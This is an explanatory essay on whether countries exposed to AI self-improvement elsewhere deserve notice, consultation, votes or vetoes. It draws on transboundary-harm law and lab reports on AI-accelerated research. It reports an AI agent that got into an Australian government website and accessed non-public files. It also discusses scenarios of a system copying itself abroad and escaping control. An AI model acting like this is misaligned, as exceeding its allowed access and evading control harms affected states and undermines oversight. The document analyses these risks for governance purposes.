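# Whether other countries should have a say when AI self-improvement in one country carries global risk

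## What is being asked, and what a say could mean

AI self-improvement, also called recursive self-improvement (RSI), is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces more capable AI systems, with people directing less and less of it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task could design better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, traces the present debate to that argument and regards the explosion as one of the speculative promises of the AI boom.

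A few companies in a few countries work on AI self-improvement. A host state is a country under whose jurisdiction this work takes place. An exposed state hosts none of the work but could be harmed by it. The question is whether host states owe exposed states a say in the work and, if so, how much.

In AI self-improvement, a company hands part of its coding and experiments to its best AI system. The next system arrives sooner and does a larger share of the work, which speeds up the one after it. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round leaves less time to check a new system before it starts helping to build its successor, which is the most important consequence for safety.

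People use "AI self-improvement" in a narrow and a wide sense. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* uses it only for AI systems that build more powerful versions of themselves without human intervention, which nobody has shown to exist. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, uses it for "AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI", which is already under way. A rule based on the narrow sense would apply to no one today, but one based on the wide sense would affect the daily work of every AI company. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, supports worldwide rules against letting AI control the development of its successors without real human oversight. The employee also warns against treating every use of AI to improve AI as that danger, since the field has long used AI in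 this way.

One of several ways harm could reach an exposed state is through loss of control. An AI system on networked computers can act wherever the network reaches, and small cases of this have already happened. *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, in The Business Times, reports that the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said in September 2026 that an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. This was far from a case of a runaway system, but a San Francisco company's agent had reached another state's files.

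Dangerous capabilities can also spread from one place to another through theft, release or imitation. Faster AI research may make AI systems better at breaking into computers or working with pathogens, along with everything else. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 17 November 2026, at its Critical level for cybersecurity and its High level for biological and chemical capabilities.

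AI self-improvement could also shift power between states. If progress in the host state runs at double speed for a year, a rival that started one year behind ends up two years behind, measured at the old pace. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes an Anthropic scenario in which companies of 100 people do the work of 10,000 or 100,000, and authoritarian surveillance becomes a serious risk. An exposed state could be worse off after such a shift even if every safeguard held, so this objection is harder to answer than a fear of accidents.

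### How far it has gone

The companies' own figures are the hardest to check. Anthropic put the share of its merged code written by its model Claude at 80% in May 2026, and human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Claude also "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, by Anthropic's own index. OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that completes well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI also counts 3.1 workdays of agent labour for each human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this measures how much work the company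 gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

Better evidence came in November from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that growth on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It guessed, with much uncertainty,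 that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Most of that came from AI assisting human researchers. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

There are good reasons to treat the doubling as tentative. It applies to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and messier work may have sped up less. In informal polls and interviews, staff using the strongest internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive. If the pace only doubled, either they overrated the gain or other steps hold the work back. Anthropic also had the right to redact METR's findings, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) lacks most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Hyperdimensional reports doubts from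 researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who complained of a lack of empirical rigour or pointed to Anthropic's fast-growing spending on compute. METR's finding on training compute answers part of the objection about compute spending, but outsiders cannot rerun the analysis.

Both companies have since reported crossing thresholds they set themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the two conditions in Anthropic's policy. Progress must be, or the company must expect it to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than extra compute or other inputs, must plausibly account for the difference. In September, Anthropic reported in a system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, that it had found no sustained doubling attributable to AI. On 10 November, it stated in a securities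 filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it had judged that model to be below the threshold, though with uncertainty. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that these statements can both be true, because the system card assesses a single model while the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. A week later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first public model at the High level for AI self-improvement.

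None of this amounts to a runaway loop. Wen's survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) found that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at producing the next ones, but that existing studies do not yet establish unrestricted or reliably accelerating self-improvement. The survey appeared five weeks before METR's report, and METR had seen internal data that few outsiders have. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The review also judged that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration. A foreign government relying on the public report would have started from too low a figure.

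### Who decides today

For now, companies make these decisions under their own safety frameworks and any national law that applies. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra and paused training of its most capable systems, then resumed training after cutting off the models' internet access. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) does not mention any foreign government taking part in these decisions. Civil society groups complained in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". China has rules on algorithms and training data. In the United States, the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves, and the White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has asked for mandatory safety rules,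 according to Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026).

### Degrees of say

Many people who want wider participation do not specify how much. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that labs in San Francisco cannot make the most important decisions alone. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) calls for people everywhere to have a "meaningful voice" in how frontier AI develops. It proposes to do this through an informed public debate, which would not give any government a right to anything. Also in September 2026, more than 27 heads of state and government called for AI to remain under human control.

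The possible rights can be ordered from weakest to strongest and compared by applying each to the same dispute. Suppose a company plans a training run in which AI systems will design most of the experiments and write nearly all the code for a stronger successor. Another country exposed to the risk argues that the company has not shown it could shut the new system down if the system copied itself to computers abroad, and that the run should wait three months while outside evaluators test this.

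The weakest say an exposed state could have is a right to be informed. Before authorizing the run, the host state must notify it of the plan, the hazards and the safeguards. The exposed state can object, but the host state need not reply, and the run starts on the planned date. The notice is still of some use, because the exposed state can harden its networks, prepare its emergency services or look for allies. How useful it is depends on what it contains and when it arrives. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in METR's report on the ground that details of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, according to NDTV. A host state could give the same reason for leaving everything important out of its notice. Much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from internal models that the public has never used, so a duty to notify other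 states only at public release would have missed them.

A right to consultation obliges the host state to talk with the exposed state before it decides. Its officials must hear the objection in good faith and weigh it. The exposed state's experts can question the shutdown tests and suggest something less disruptive than a three-month delay, perhaps a run without internet access. They may persuade the host state, but if they don't, the run goes ahead, and the exposed state has little way to tell whether the officials weighed its objection.

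A duty to answer in writing deals with that problem. The host state has to answer the objection point by point and give reasons for whatever it rejects. It might reply that evaluators have already tested the shutdown procedure, or that a three-month delay would let a less careful competitor take the lead. It still makes the decision, and the run can start the day after it sends the reply. But its reasons are on record, and a parliament, a court or another government can hold it to them if the shutdown later fails.

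When states vote in a joint body, the host state no longer decides alone. If the body has 21 members and decides by simple majority, the exposed state needs ten others to vote with it to impose the delay. If only nine do, the run starts on time, and the exposed state has lost fairly, by a procedure in which it took part. The outcome therefore depends heavily on which states belong to the body and what majority it requires. If approving a run requires unanimity, any member can veto it.

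A veto lets the exposed state stop the run by itself, even if every other country would allow it. It comes from a consent requirement, a rule that the run may not begin until that state agrees. The host state can offer to wait, admit the evaluators or pay compensation, but if the exposed state still refuses, the run does not happen. Unless the rule requires a justification, the exposed state may refuse for reasons unrelated to the shutdown procedure, such as wanting a trade concession or access to the finished model.

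The widest gap on this ladder is between the written answer and the vote. A host state that owes only notice, consultation or reasons can still go ahead, perhaps after some delay and embarrassment, but one that has accepted a vote or a veto can be stopped. The objection that foreign governments must not be able to block research at home therefore applies only to the top of the ladder. The higher rungs also depend on the lowest, since a state that does not know what a training run involves has no good basis for voting on it.

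### Law, fairness and practice

How high exposed states should stand on the ladder involves three questions, about law, fairness and feasibility, and people often treat an answer to one as settling the others. Existing law may already require something of a host state. The main candidate is the no-harm rule, the customary duty of states to take care that activities under their control do not cause significant harm to other states. Fairness may require more or less than the law does, and a gap in the treaties is not evidence either way about what is fair. Whether a procedure could work depends on speed, verification and what the host state stands to gain by cooperating, and a right with a strong moral case may still fail on all three.

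Recent statements address different questions that are easily confused. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that "you cannot govern technology you do not understand", and argued for sharing best practices instead of global regulation. This practical point may count against giving poorly informed states a vote, but it does not show that the host state owes them nothing, and it gives them a fair reason to ask for more information. Altman's remark about San Francisco is about fairness, or at least legitimacy, and does not commit anyone to a particular procedure. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that a pause by one lab alone would only change who leads, and proposed a verifiable mechanism across labs in several countries, according to The Next Web. This is also a practical argument. The mechanism might succeed with only the host states and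 their companies taking part, in which case exposed states would be safer but still have no say.

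## Whether the law on cross-border harm covers AI self-improvement

There is no treaty on AI self-improvement, so any duty a host state already owes other countries must come from older, more general law, above all the no-harm rule. It is a customary rule, binding on states because they have long followed it and accept it as law. Courts and arbitrators have worked out what it requires case by case, mostly in disputes over smoke and rivers. The fullest written version is *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of jurists that codifies and develops international law.

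### The cases behind the rule

The oldest case concerns a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes drifted across the border and damaged crops and forests in the US state of Washington. Canada and the United States went to arbitration. The tribunal's final award, in 1941, held that Canada had to ensure that the smelter's conduct complied with international law, and that the smelter must stop causing damage by fumes in Washington. The rule applied only if the injury was serious and the evidence clear and convincing. The smelter belonged to a private company, as the leading AI systems do, but Canada was still responsible because it governed the territory the fumes came from. The case was easy in one respect, because the damage had already happened and scientists had measured it. A state worried about a training run in another country would be complaining about harm that might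 never occur.

*Corfu Channel* (1949) added a duty to warn. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, held Albania responsible because it must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the Court did not find that Albania had laid them. The Court also held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. It based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity" rather than a treaty about mines, but the duty applied only because Albania knew of the danger. A government that has read a company's report of a dangerous capability would find it hard to claim that it did not know.

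Neither case settles when a government must tell other countries about a planned project. Principle 19 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at the 1992 Earth Summit, calls for "prior and timely notification" of activities that may significantly harm the environment across a border, and for consultation "at an early stage and in good faith". Pemmaraju (2023), in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*, links the principle to the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and the two nuclear conventions that followed it. The declaration is not binding, but the ICJ has since given parts of it more legal force.

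In *Pulp Mills* (2010), the ICJ found that Uruguay had breached a treaty with Argentina by authorizing two mills on their shared river without first informing the river's joint commission. The Court also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment when a planned industrial activity may cause significant harm across a border, particularly to a shared resource. It left the content of the assessment to each state's own law. Argentina failed to prove that the one mill in operation had polluted the river in breach of the treaty, and the Court did not order Uruguay to dismantle the mill, which kept running.

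The Court set out the order of a state's duties in *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua* (2015). A state must first find out whether a planned activity carries a risk of significant cross-border harm. If it does, the state must carry out an assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify the other country and consult it in good faith where that is needed to settle on preventive measures. Costa Rica broke the rule by building a road along the San Juan River without an assessment, although Nicaragua could not prove that the road had done significant harm. Nicaragua's dredging carried too little risk to require an assessment. This order favours the host state, which carries out the first check itself. If it finds no significant risk, the later duties don't arise unless someone successfully challenges that finding.

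Until recently these were disputes between neighbours. In its climate advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, the ICJ held that the customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm also protects the climate system, which every country shares. The Court called for a stringent standard of care, which includes regulating private companies. It added that a state can be responsible for its own part in the damage even if many others contributed. Advisory opinions do not bind states, but the Institut de Droit International (2025), a learned society of international lawyers, took account of this one in a resolution later that year, which also recalled the 2001 draft articles.

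### What the draft articles require

The draft articles apply to lawful activities that carry a risk of significant transboundary harm through their "physical consequences". The Commission considered attaching a list of hazardous activities but decided against it, partly because new technology would soon put the list out of date. The fact that the articles don't mention AI therefore doesn't show whether they cover it.

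The articles define risk as the combined effect of how likely an accident is and how bad it would be. The definition includes a high probability of significant harm and "a low probability of causing disastrous transboundary harm". It therefore covers both a factory that will almost certainly pollute a neighbour's wells and a reactor that is almost certain not to melt down. It excludes a very low probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous. To count as significant, harm must be measurable by objective standards and more than detectable, but it need not be serious or substantial.

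Risk is judged by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, so a government cannot escape the articles by failing to look for risks. It has to identify dangerous activities and keep doing so, because an activity that was safe at the start may become dangerous later. The Commission gives the example of a reservoir that becomes dangerous after an earthquake.

The host state must then take all appropriate measures to prevent the harm or at least minimize the risk. Under this duty of due diligence, the state need not guarantee that nothing goes wrong, but it must show the care expected of a good government, and more hazardous activities require more care. To explain due diligence, the Commission drew on the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, which concerned warships that British yards had built for the Confederacy. Britain argued that due diligence was the care governments ordinarily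 take in their domestic affairs. The tribunal objected that this overlooked a state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. On this view, a host state could not excuse itself by pointing out that its laws leave AI safety to the companies.

No activity covered by the articles may go ahead without the host state's permission, and a major change to an existing activity needs fresh permission. The Commission gives "large-scale employment of new technology in an existing activity" as a possible example of a major change. If the articles covered a company's research at all, handing most of that research to AI agents would be such a change. Existing activities need review too. Before giving permission, the host state must make sure that someone has assessed the possible harm to other countries. The company may do the assessment, but the government is responsible for its conclusions.

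If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the host state must notify the exposed states and send them the technical information behind it, including the raw data and analysis. The exposed states have up to six months to reply, and the host state may not decide whether to authorize the activity until they have done so. Any of the states concerned can then ask for consultations, which must aim at preventive measures acceptable to both sides. In these consultations, the states weigh, among other things, the degree of risk, the benefits of the activity to the host state, the cost of prevention, whether the work could be done more safely, and the standards the exposed state applies to similar work at home. Because of this last factor, an exposed state that does not restrict its own AI companies would be in a weak position to demand restrictions elsewhere.

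If the talks fail, the host state may authorize the activity, but it must still take the exposed state's interests into account, and the exposed state keeps any other legal rights. The Commission wrote that without this permission, the exposed state would in effect have a veto. While the activity lasts, the host state must continue to prevent harm and exchange information, and it must have a plan for emergencies.

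An exposed state that has received no notice can still request it if it has reasonable grounds and sets them out in writing. If the host state refuses, it must explain why in writing. If the exposed state isn't satisfied, the two must consult promptly. During consultations, the exposed state can ask for safeguards and, where appropriate, a suspension of the activity for a reasonable period. This goes a little further than plain consultation because it includes a written answer, though only on whether the host state had to give notice.

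The host state may still withhold information that is vital to its national security or that it needs to keep private to protect industrial secrets and intellectual property. The Commission meant this exception to be narrow. Even a state that relies on it must provide as much information as it can, such as a general description of the risk and of the type and extent of the possible harm. A host state could therefore keep a training method secret, but it could not use that secrecy to justify withholding all information about the possible harm.

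The articles do not bind states as treaty law. Pemmaraju, the International Law Commission's former special rapporteur on the subject, recounts that the UN General Assembly took note of them. The Commission's web page on the project, *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, lists no treaty based on them. They are also absent from the legal resolutions of the Assembly's 2025–26 session listed in the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)*. The articles carry legal weight mainly where they match customary international law. The ICJ's judgments support assessment, notification and consultation, but the Court has not held that custom requires a six-month wait or a suspension on request.

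### Why the law stops short of a veto

The refusal of a veto goes back to a dispute over Lac Lanoux, a lake in the French Pyrenees. Its water flowed down the River Carol through about 25 kilometres of France before entering Spain. While still in France, the river fed a canal that belonged to the Spanish town of Puigcerdà. The French electricity company wanted to dam the lake, raise its capacity from 17 to 70 million cubic metres, and divert the water towards the River Ariège to generate power. In the final plan, a tunnel would return the same quantity of water to the Carol above the canal. France and Spain had argued about the lake on and off since 1917, and their joint commissions had settled nothing. Spain maintained that France could not begin the project without its agreement.

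In *Lake Lanoux (France v. Spain)* (1957), the arbitral tribunal considered what would happen if prior agreement were required and the two states could not agree. The state that normally had the power to decide would lose it through the other's "unconditional and arbitrary opposition", which would amount to a veto. The tribunal would accept such a restriction on sovereignty only on clear and convincing evidence, and it found none in custom. The first draft of a 1923 convention on hydraulic power had required agreement between the states, but governments rejected that wording and kept their freedom to build.

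Spain also relied on an 1866 agreement that required each country to notify the other of works that might change a shared river. It argued that notice would be pointless without a right to refuse. The tribunal replied that if the two countries had wanted to require consent, they would not have needed to mention notice separately, since nobody can obtain consent without first giving notice. Notice was useful even without a right to refuse, because it allowed the other country to claim compensation and protect its interests in time.

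The tribunal did require real consultation, based on the 1866 agreement and on good faith. France had to do more than take note of complaints. It had to consider every Spanish interest that the works might affect, including interests not protected by a legal right, and satisfy them as far as its own interests allowed. A state that broke off talks without justification, caused abnormal delay or systematically refused to consider the other side's proposals could face sanctions. France also could not avoid giving notice by declaring the project harmless, because Spain was the sole judge of its own interests. The tribunal concluded that France had met its obligations. The two countries later signed the *Agreement Between the Government of the French Republic and the Spanish Government* (published online by the International Water Law Project), under which the electricity company must return as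 much water as it diverts.

Defenders of a host state's freedom can cite this award, but it has a limit that matters for AI. The tribunal had already found that the French plan would not change the flow of water into Spain, so it did not decide whether an upstream state may seriously harm a downstream one. Under the award, an exposed state cannot block a project by refusing consent, but that does not make a seriously harmful project lawful. The tribunal warned that a state which goes ahead during a dispute risks having to answer for it later, though this is little help to an exposed state if the harm is a catastrophe.

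Another passage is relevant to the fear that AI self-improvement will shift power between states. Spain worried that once France controlled the flow, it could cut off the water in a later quarrel. The Arbitral Tribunal replied that technology keeps giving states new ways to break their promises, and that the risk of misuse had "so far" not led to a rule that states need the consent of those they might threaten before possessing such means. It knew of no rule against a state putting itself in a position to seriously injure its neighbour. An exposed state that objects only to the host state's growing power would have little support in this branch of the law, even if its fear is well founded.

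### Arguments for extending the rule to AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that existing international law requires states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They begin with the claim that this risk is not zero, although nobody agrees on its size. They then apply the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures where waiting could do irreversible harm. In their view, this is a general principle of international law that binds states beyond environmental matters. They combine it with the human right to life, which obliges a state to protect people from threats as well as to refrain from killing them. In their reading, the two together require governments to act before the science is settled.

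The argument from precaution is less secure. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal content is still disputed, and the International Law Commission, following the Rio Declaration, describes it as "a very general rule of conduct of prudence". The right to life is much better established, but it is less clear to whom a state owes it. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main civil rights treaty, has extended the right to life to people abroad whom a state's activities affect in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way. Of the two host states that matter most, the United States has long rejected applying the treaty abroad in this way, and China has signed the treaty but not ratified it.

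Even if the whole argument succeeds, it does not entitle exposed states to notification or consultation. It concludes that a host state must regulate, which the host could do strictly without telling any other government. The right to life also belongs to people, whereas notification and consultation are owed to states. The argument does provide a reason to demand a high standard of care, which an exposed state could use in consultations obtained on some other ground.

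The other attempt comes from the law on cyber operations, where lawyers have already had to extend the no-harm rule from air pollution to software. Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, treats it as a general rule that can extend to new fields. He counts both non-physical harm and harm that builds up from many small incidents as relevant. He finds widespread support for a duty to act against harmful operations that are under way or imminent. That duty fits cases like the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian government website in June well. If such an intrusion were still going on and the United States knew of it, it would be hard to deny that the United States had a duty to help stop it.

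There is less support for a duty to give notice in advance. Kreuzer writes that states are reluctant to commit to a duty to notify in cyberspace, and sees only its "nascent emergence". Some governments worry about their capacity to comply. Technologically powerful states, which are also the ones likely to host AI self-improvement, have often preferred to keep their legal views ambiguous. Another weakness of the analogy is that most cyber law deals with attacks, which are already hostile. A training run is ordinary research that may or may not produce something dangerous, so a duty to stop attacks does not imply a duty to announce training runs.

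### What "physical consequences" leaves out

The strictest reading of the draft articles would exclude AI research. The International Law Commission wanted to keep the subject manageable and to leave out harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. It therefore required that an activity have a physical quality and that the harm abroad flow from that quality. A data centre's cooling water or power plant could bring it within the articles in the usual way, but the danger of a self-improving system comes from what its software can do rather than from the physical effects of its hardware.

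One reply to the objection is that software has physical effects. An AI system that disabled a power grid abroad could kill hospital patients, which would meet the articles' definition of harm as harm to persons, property or the environment. But this doesn't show that the deaths would result from a physical quality of the training run. Stolen files or a manipulated election fit the articles even less well, and an economic shock is the kind of harm the Commission set out to exclude. The Commission's wording therefore supports the objection in most cases.

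Its reach is limited, however, because it concerns only the scope of the draft articles, not all of customary international law. The Commission chose the physical test to make its task manageable, and did not claim that states have no duties to each other outside it. The duty in *Corfu Channel* covers acts contrary to the rights of other states and has no physical test, although the case itself was about mines. A host state that knows an AI system under its jurisdiction is about to attack computers abroad would still have to warn the countries at risk and take reasonable steps to stop the attack. But it could refuse the rest of the procedure, including the six-month wait and the formal consultations before a training run.

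A Cambridge article of 2021 goes further and argues that even pandemic contagion does not count as transboundary harm. If this is right, the law looks unlikely to cover harm from AI, since a virus is a physical thing that crosses borders and kills people. But the comparison fits some AI risks better than others. Unlike a natural outbreak, a training run has a planned start and someone who could refuse permission, so it is more like work in a laboratory that handles dangerous pathogens. An AI system that had escaped and was spreading between networks would be more like contagion. Excluding contagion from the no-harm rule would put the duties to notify and consult before a training run in doubt, but it would not cancel a separate duty to warn of a known danger or the duty to protect life at home.

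### When many hands are involved

Harm from AI may pass through several people before it reaches its victims. A company could train a model in one country, a thief could copy it to a second, and a criminal there could use it against a hospital in a third. The International Law Commission discussed a similar problem with stockpiled weapons. Its articles cover the risk that a weapons depot explodes, because that risk comes from the explosives themselves, but not the risk that someone uses the weapons in a war, because stockpiling them does not entail that use.

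Leaving aside the physical test, the depot example helps sort AI risks. A system that escapes its developers is like the explosion, an accident arising from the nature of the work. A criminal's deliberate use of a model is more like the use of the weapons in war. Theft falls somewhere between the two, because a host state can require companies to guard their models and would show poor diligence if it didn't. The 2025 climate opinion helps a little, since it rejects the excuse that others also contributed. But climate scientists can estimate each country's share of emissions, and there is no comparable method for dividing blame for a stolen model.

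A long chain of causes is mainly a problem for compensation claims, where the injured state must show that the host state's failure led to its loss. Due diligence depends on conduct, that is, on whether the host state regulated and supervised with proper care. The Commission was slow to accept this. According to Pemmaraju, the first rapporteur's outline gave other states no right of action for failure to follow the preventive steps alone, and his successor would have allowed redress only if harm resulted. The ICJ's ruling against Costa Rica shows that failing to carry out a required assessment is wrongful even without proof of harm. The objection therefore doesn't defeat the duties to regulate, assess and supervise, or the duty to warn if the host state learns of a theft or an imminent attack.

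Governments also worried about being held responsible for companies they could not supervise. They had in mind the Bhopal disaster in India, at a chemical plant controlled by a US multinational. A country that rents out data centres to a foreign AI company could raise the same worry today. The draft articles place the main duty on the state in whose territory the activity takes place. Due diligence makes some allowance for a country's resources, but the United States could hardly claim to lack the means to find out what its own AI companies are doing.

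### When nobody agrees on the risk

Estimates of the danger from AI self-improvement differ so widely that a host state may honestly deny there is a significant risk. METR judged that Anthropic's July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, and many researchers would put the danger lower. But the draft articles cover even low probabilities of disaster. Suppose a power failure has a 50% chance of costing a neighbouring country $10 million, and an AI accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of costing the world $1 trillion. The expected losses are $5 million and $1 billion. A sceptic who thinks the AI accident is a hundred times less likely still gets an expected loss of $10 million, twice that of the power failure. The Commission did not tell states to calculate expected losses, but the example shows why a disagreement about probability need not change the result.

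The probability must have some evidence behind it, however. The International Law Commission holds that a host state does not generally bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, and it expects an exposed state to substantiate its concern. In a dispute over dams on the Danube, the ICJ ruled that uncertain ecological dangers did not entitle Hungary to end a treaty, but it told both countries to "look afresh" at the environmental effects of the power plant.

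Much the same should hold for AI. The duty to find out whether a serious risk exists still applies when the size of the risk is disputed, and is most useful then. The companies' own thresholds make this duty harder to avoid. Once OpenAI has placed a public model at its High level for AI self-improvement, a host state has specific grounds for an assessment, although a company's label does not prove a risk of disaster. The duty to notify other states is less certain. Under *Costa Rica v. Nicaragua*, it applies only if an assessment confirms a significant risk, so a host state that reasonably finds no such risk may keep the finding to itself. The draft articles would let the exposed state demand written reasons and then consultations, but customary law may not give it those rights.

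If the assessment confirms a risk of global catastrophe, every country is an exposed state, which makes consultation difficult in practice. The Commission expected most activities to involve only a few states, which would deal with each other directly. Where information might affect a large number of states, it suggested using international organizations. Notifying more than 190 governments is easy, but the river cases never involved consulting that many in good faith, on a file full of trade and military secrets.

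## How notice and consultation work under the Espoo Convention

The International Court of Justice requires host states to assess, notify and consult, but leaves most of the details to them. The Espoo Convention supplies those details for the states that have joined it. Governments adopted it in Espoo, Finland, on 25 February 1991, and it entered into force on 10 September 1997. The amended text is the *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which provides the secretariat. Under the convention, the host state is the "party of origin" and the exposed state is the "affected party".

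The convention's 45 parties are 44 states and the European Union. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context (Espoo Convention)* lists them, and neither the United States nor China is included. Nearly all are in Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia, and Canada is the only one in the Americas. The United States could join at any time because it belongs to UNECE. China is not a UNECE member, and states outside UNECE cannot apply until every party that belonged to the convention in February 2001 has ratified an amendment that opens it to them. UN Today reports that two of these ratifications are still missing. The Council of the European Union's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2026) says that in June 2026 the EU urged the United Kingdom and Armenia to ratify before the parties' meeting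 that December. Even after the remaining ratifications, China would need the other parties' approval to join.

### What a host state must announce

A host state must notify other states if an activity is on the convention's list and is likely to cause significant harm across a border. The list has 22 headings, which include oil refineries, nuclear reactors, large dams, motorways and intensive livestock farms. Many entries set a minimum size, such as a heat output of 300 megawatts for a power station or more than 85,000 broilers for a chicken farm. It is usually easy to tell whether a project is on the list, so disputes are mainly about whether significant harm is likely.

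An exposed state can ask the host state to discuss treating an unlisted activity as if it were listed. The two states may consider the activity's size, location and effects, including effects far from the site, but the convention applies only if both agree. If the host state refuses, the exposed state can do nothing more under the convention, because the expert commissions that settle disputes about likely harm deal only with listed activities. The Espoo list is clearer than a general test, but it allows a host state to keep a new kind of hazard outside the convention by refusing to agree.

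Two definitions narrow the convention further. It covers only activities that need a decision from a public authority under national law, which leaves out projects that a company may start without a permit. It also excludes effects that are exclusively global. For example, smoke that drifts from a coal plant into a neighbouring country counts, but not the plant's contribution to global warming on its own.

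### From the notice to the final decision

Suppose a country plans an oil refinery beside a river that flows into another country. It must notify any country it considers may be affected as early as possible, and no later than it informs its own public. Outsiders can therefore tell that the notice is late if people near the site have received an official announcement and the downstream government has heard nothing. The notice must describe the refinery, include any available information about its effects across the border, state what kind of decision the authorities will make and set a reasonable deadline for a reply.

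The exposed state must reply by the deadline and say whether it wants to take part. If it declines or doesn't answer, the host state owes it nothing more under the procedure and can decide under its own law whether to carry out an assessment. The flow chart in the Finnish Environment Institute's *Guidance on the Practical Application of the Espoo Convention* (2003) ends at this point for a state that is not interested. The rule is harsh on a government with few officials, which could lose its part in the procedure by overlooking a letter.

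If the exposed state wants to take part, the host state sends it a timetable for comments and the relevant information about the refinery. The host state's experts cannot easily survey a river in another country, so the exposed state must, on request, promptly supply what it can reasonably obtain about its own environment, such as data on its fish stocks.

The host state must then produce the assessment documents before it authorizes the refinery. They must describe the project, its likely effects and the measures to reduce them. Where appropriate, they must also describe reasonable alternatives, such as another site or technology, and the option of not building. Without these alternatives, the exposed state could discuss only how to make a plan the host had already chosen less harmful. The documents must also disclose the methods, assumptions and data behind the predictions, as well as gaps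 in knowledge, so the exposed state's experts can check the analysis for mistakes.

The host state sends these documents to the exposed state, and the two governments arrange for them to reach the authorities and public in the areas likely to be affected. People there can send comments or objections to the authority that will decide on the refinery, and the host state must give them an opportunity equivalent to the one it gives its own residents. A fisherman downstream can object even if his government is content with the plan. No article covers translation, and the Finnish guidance suggests that neighbours discuss in advance who will translate the documents and how to share the costs.

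Once the documents are complete, the host state must start consultations without undue delay. The two states agree at the outset how long these will last. They can discuss alternatives, ways to reduce the harm, and monitoring at the host state's expense. The convention sets no minimum period and doesn't require the states to reach agreement, so the host state can still approve the refinery even if they don't agree on any changes.

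In its final decision, the host state must take due account of the assessment, the comments and the consultations. It must send the exposed state the decision and the reasons for it. The host state need not answer every objection point by point, but it would struggle to show that it had taken due account of a serious objection it ignored. The International Association for Impact Assessment's summary, *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context*, confirms that exposed states have no right of veto. The Lac Lanoux award took the same position.

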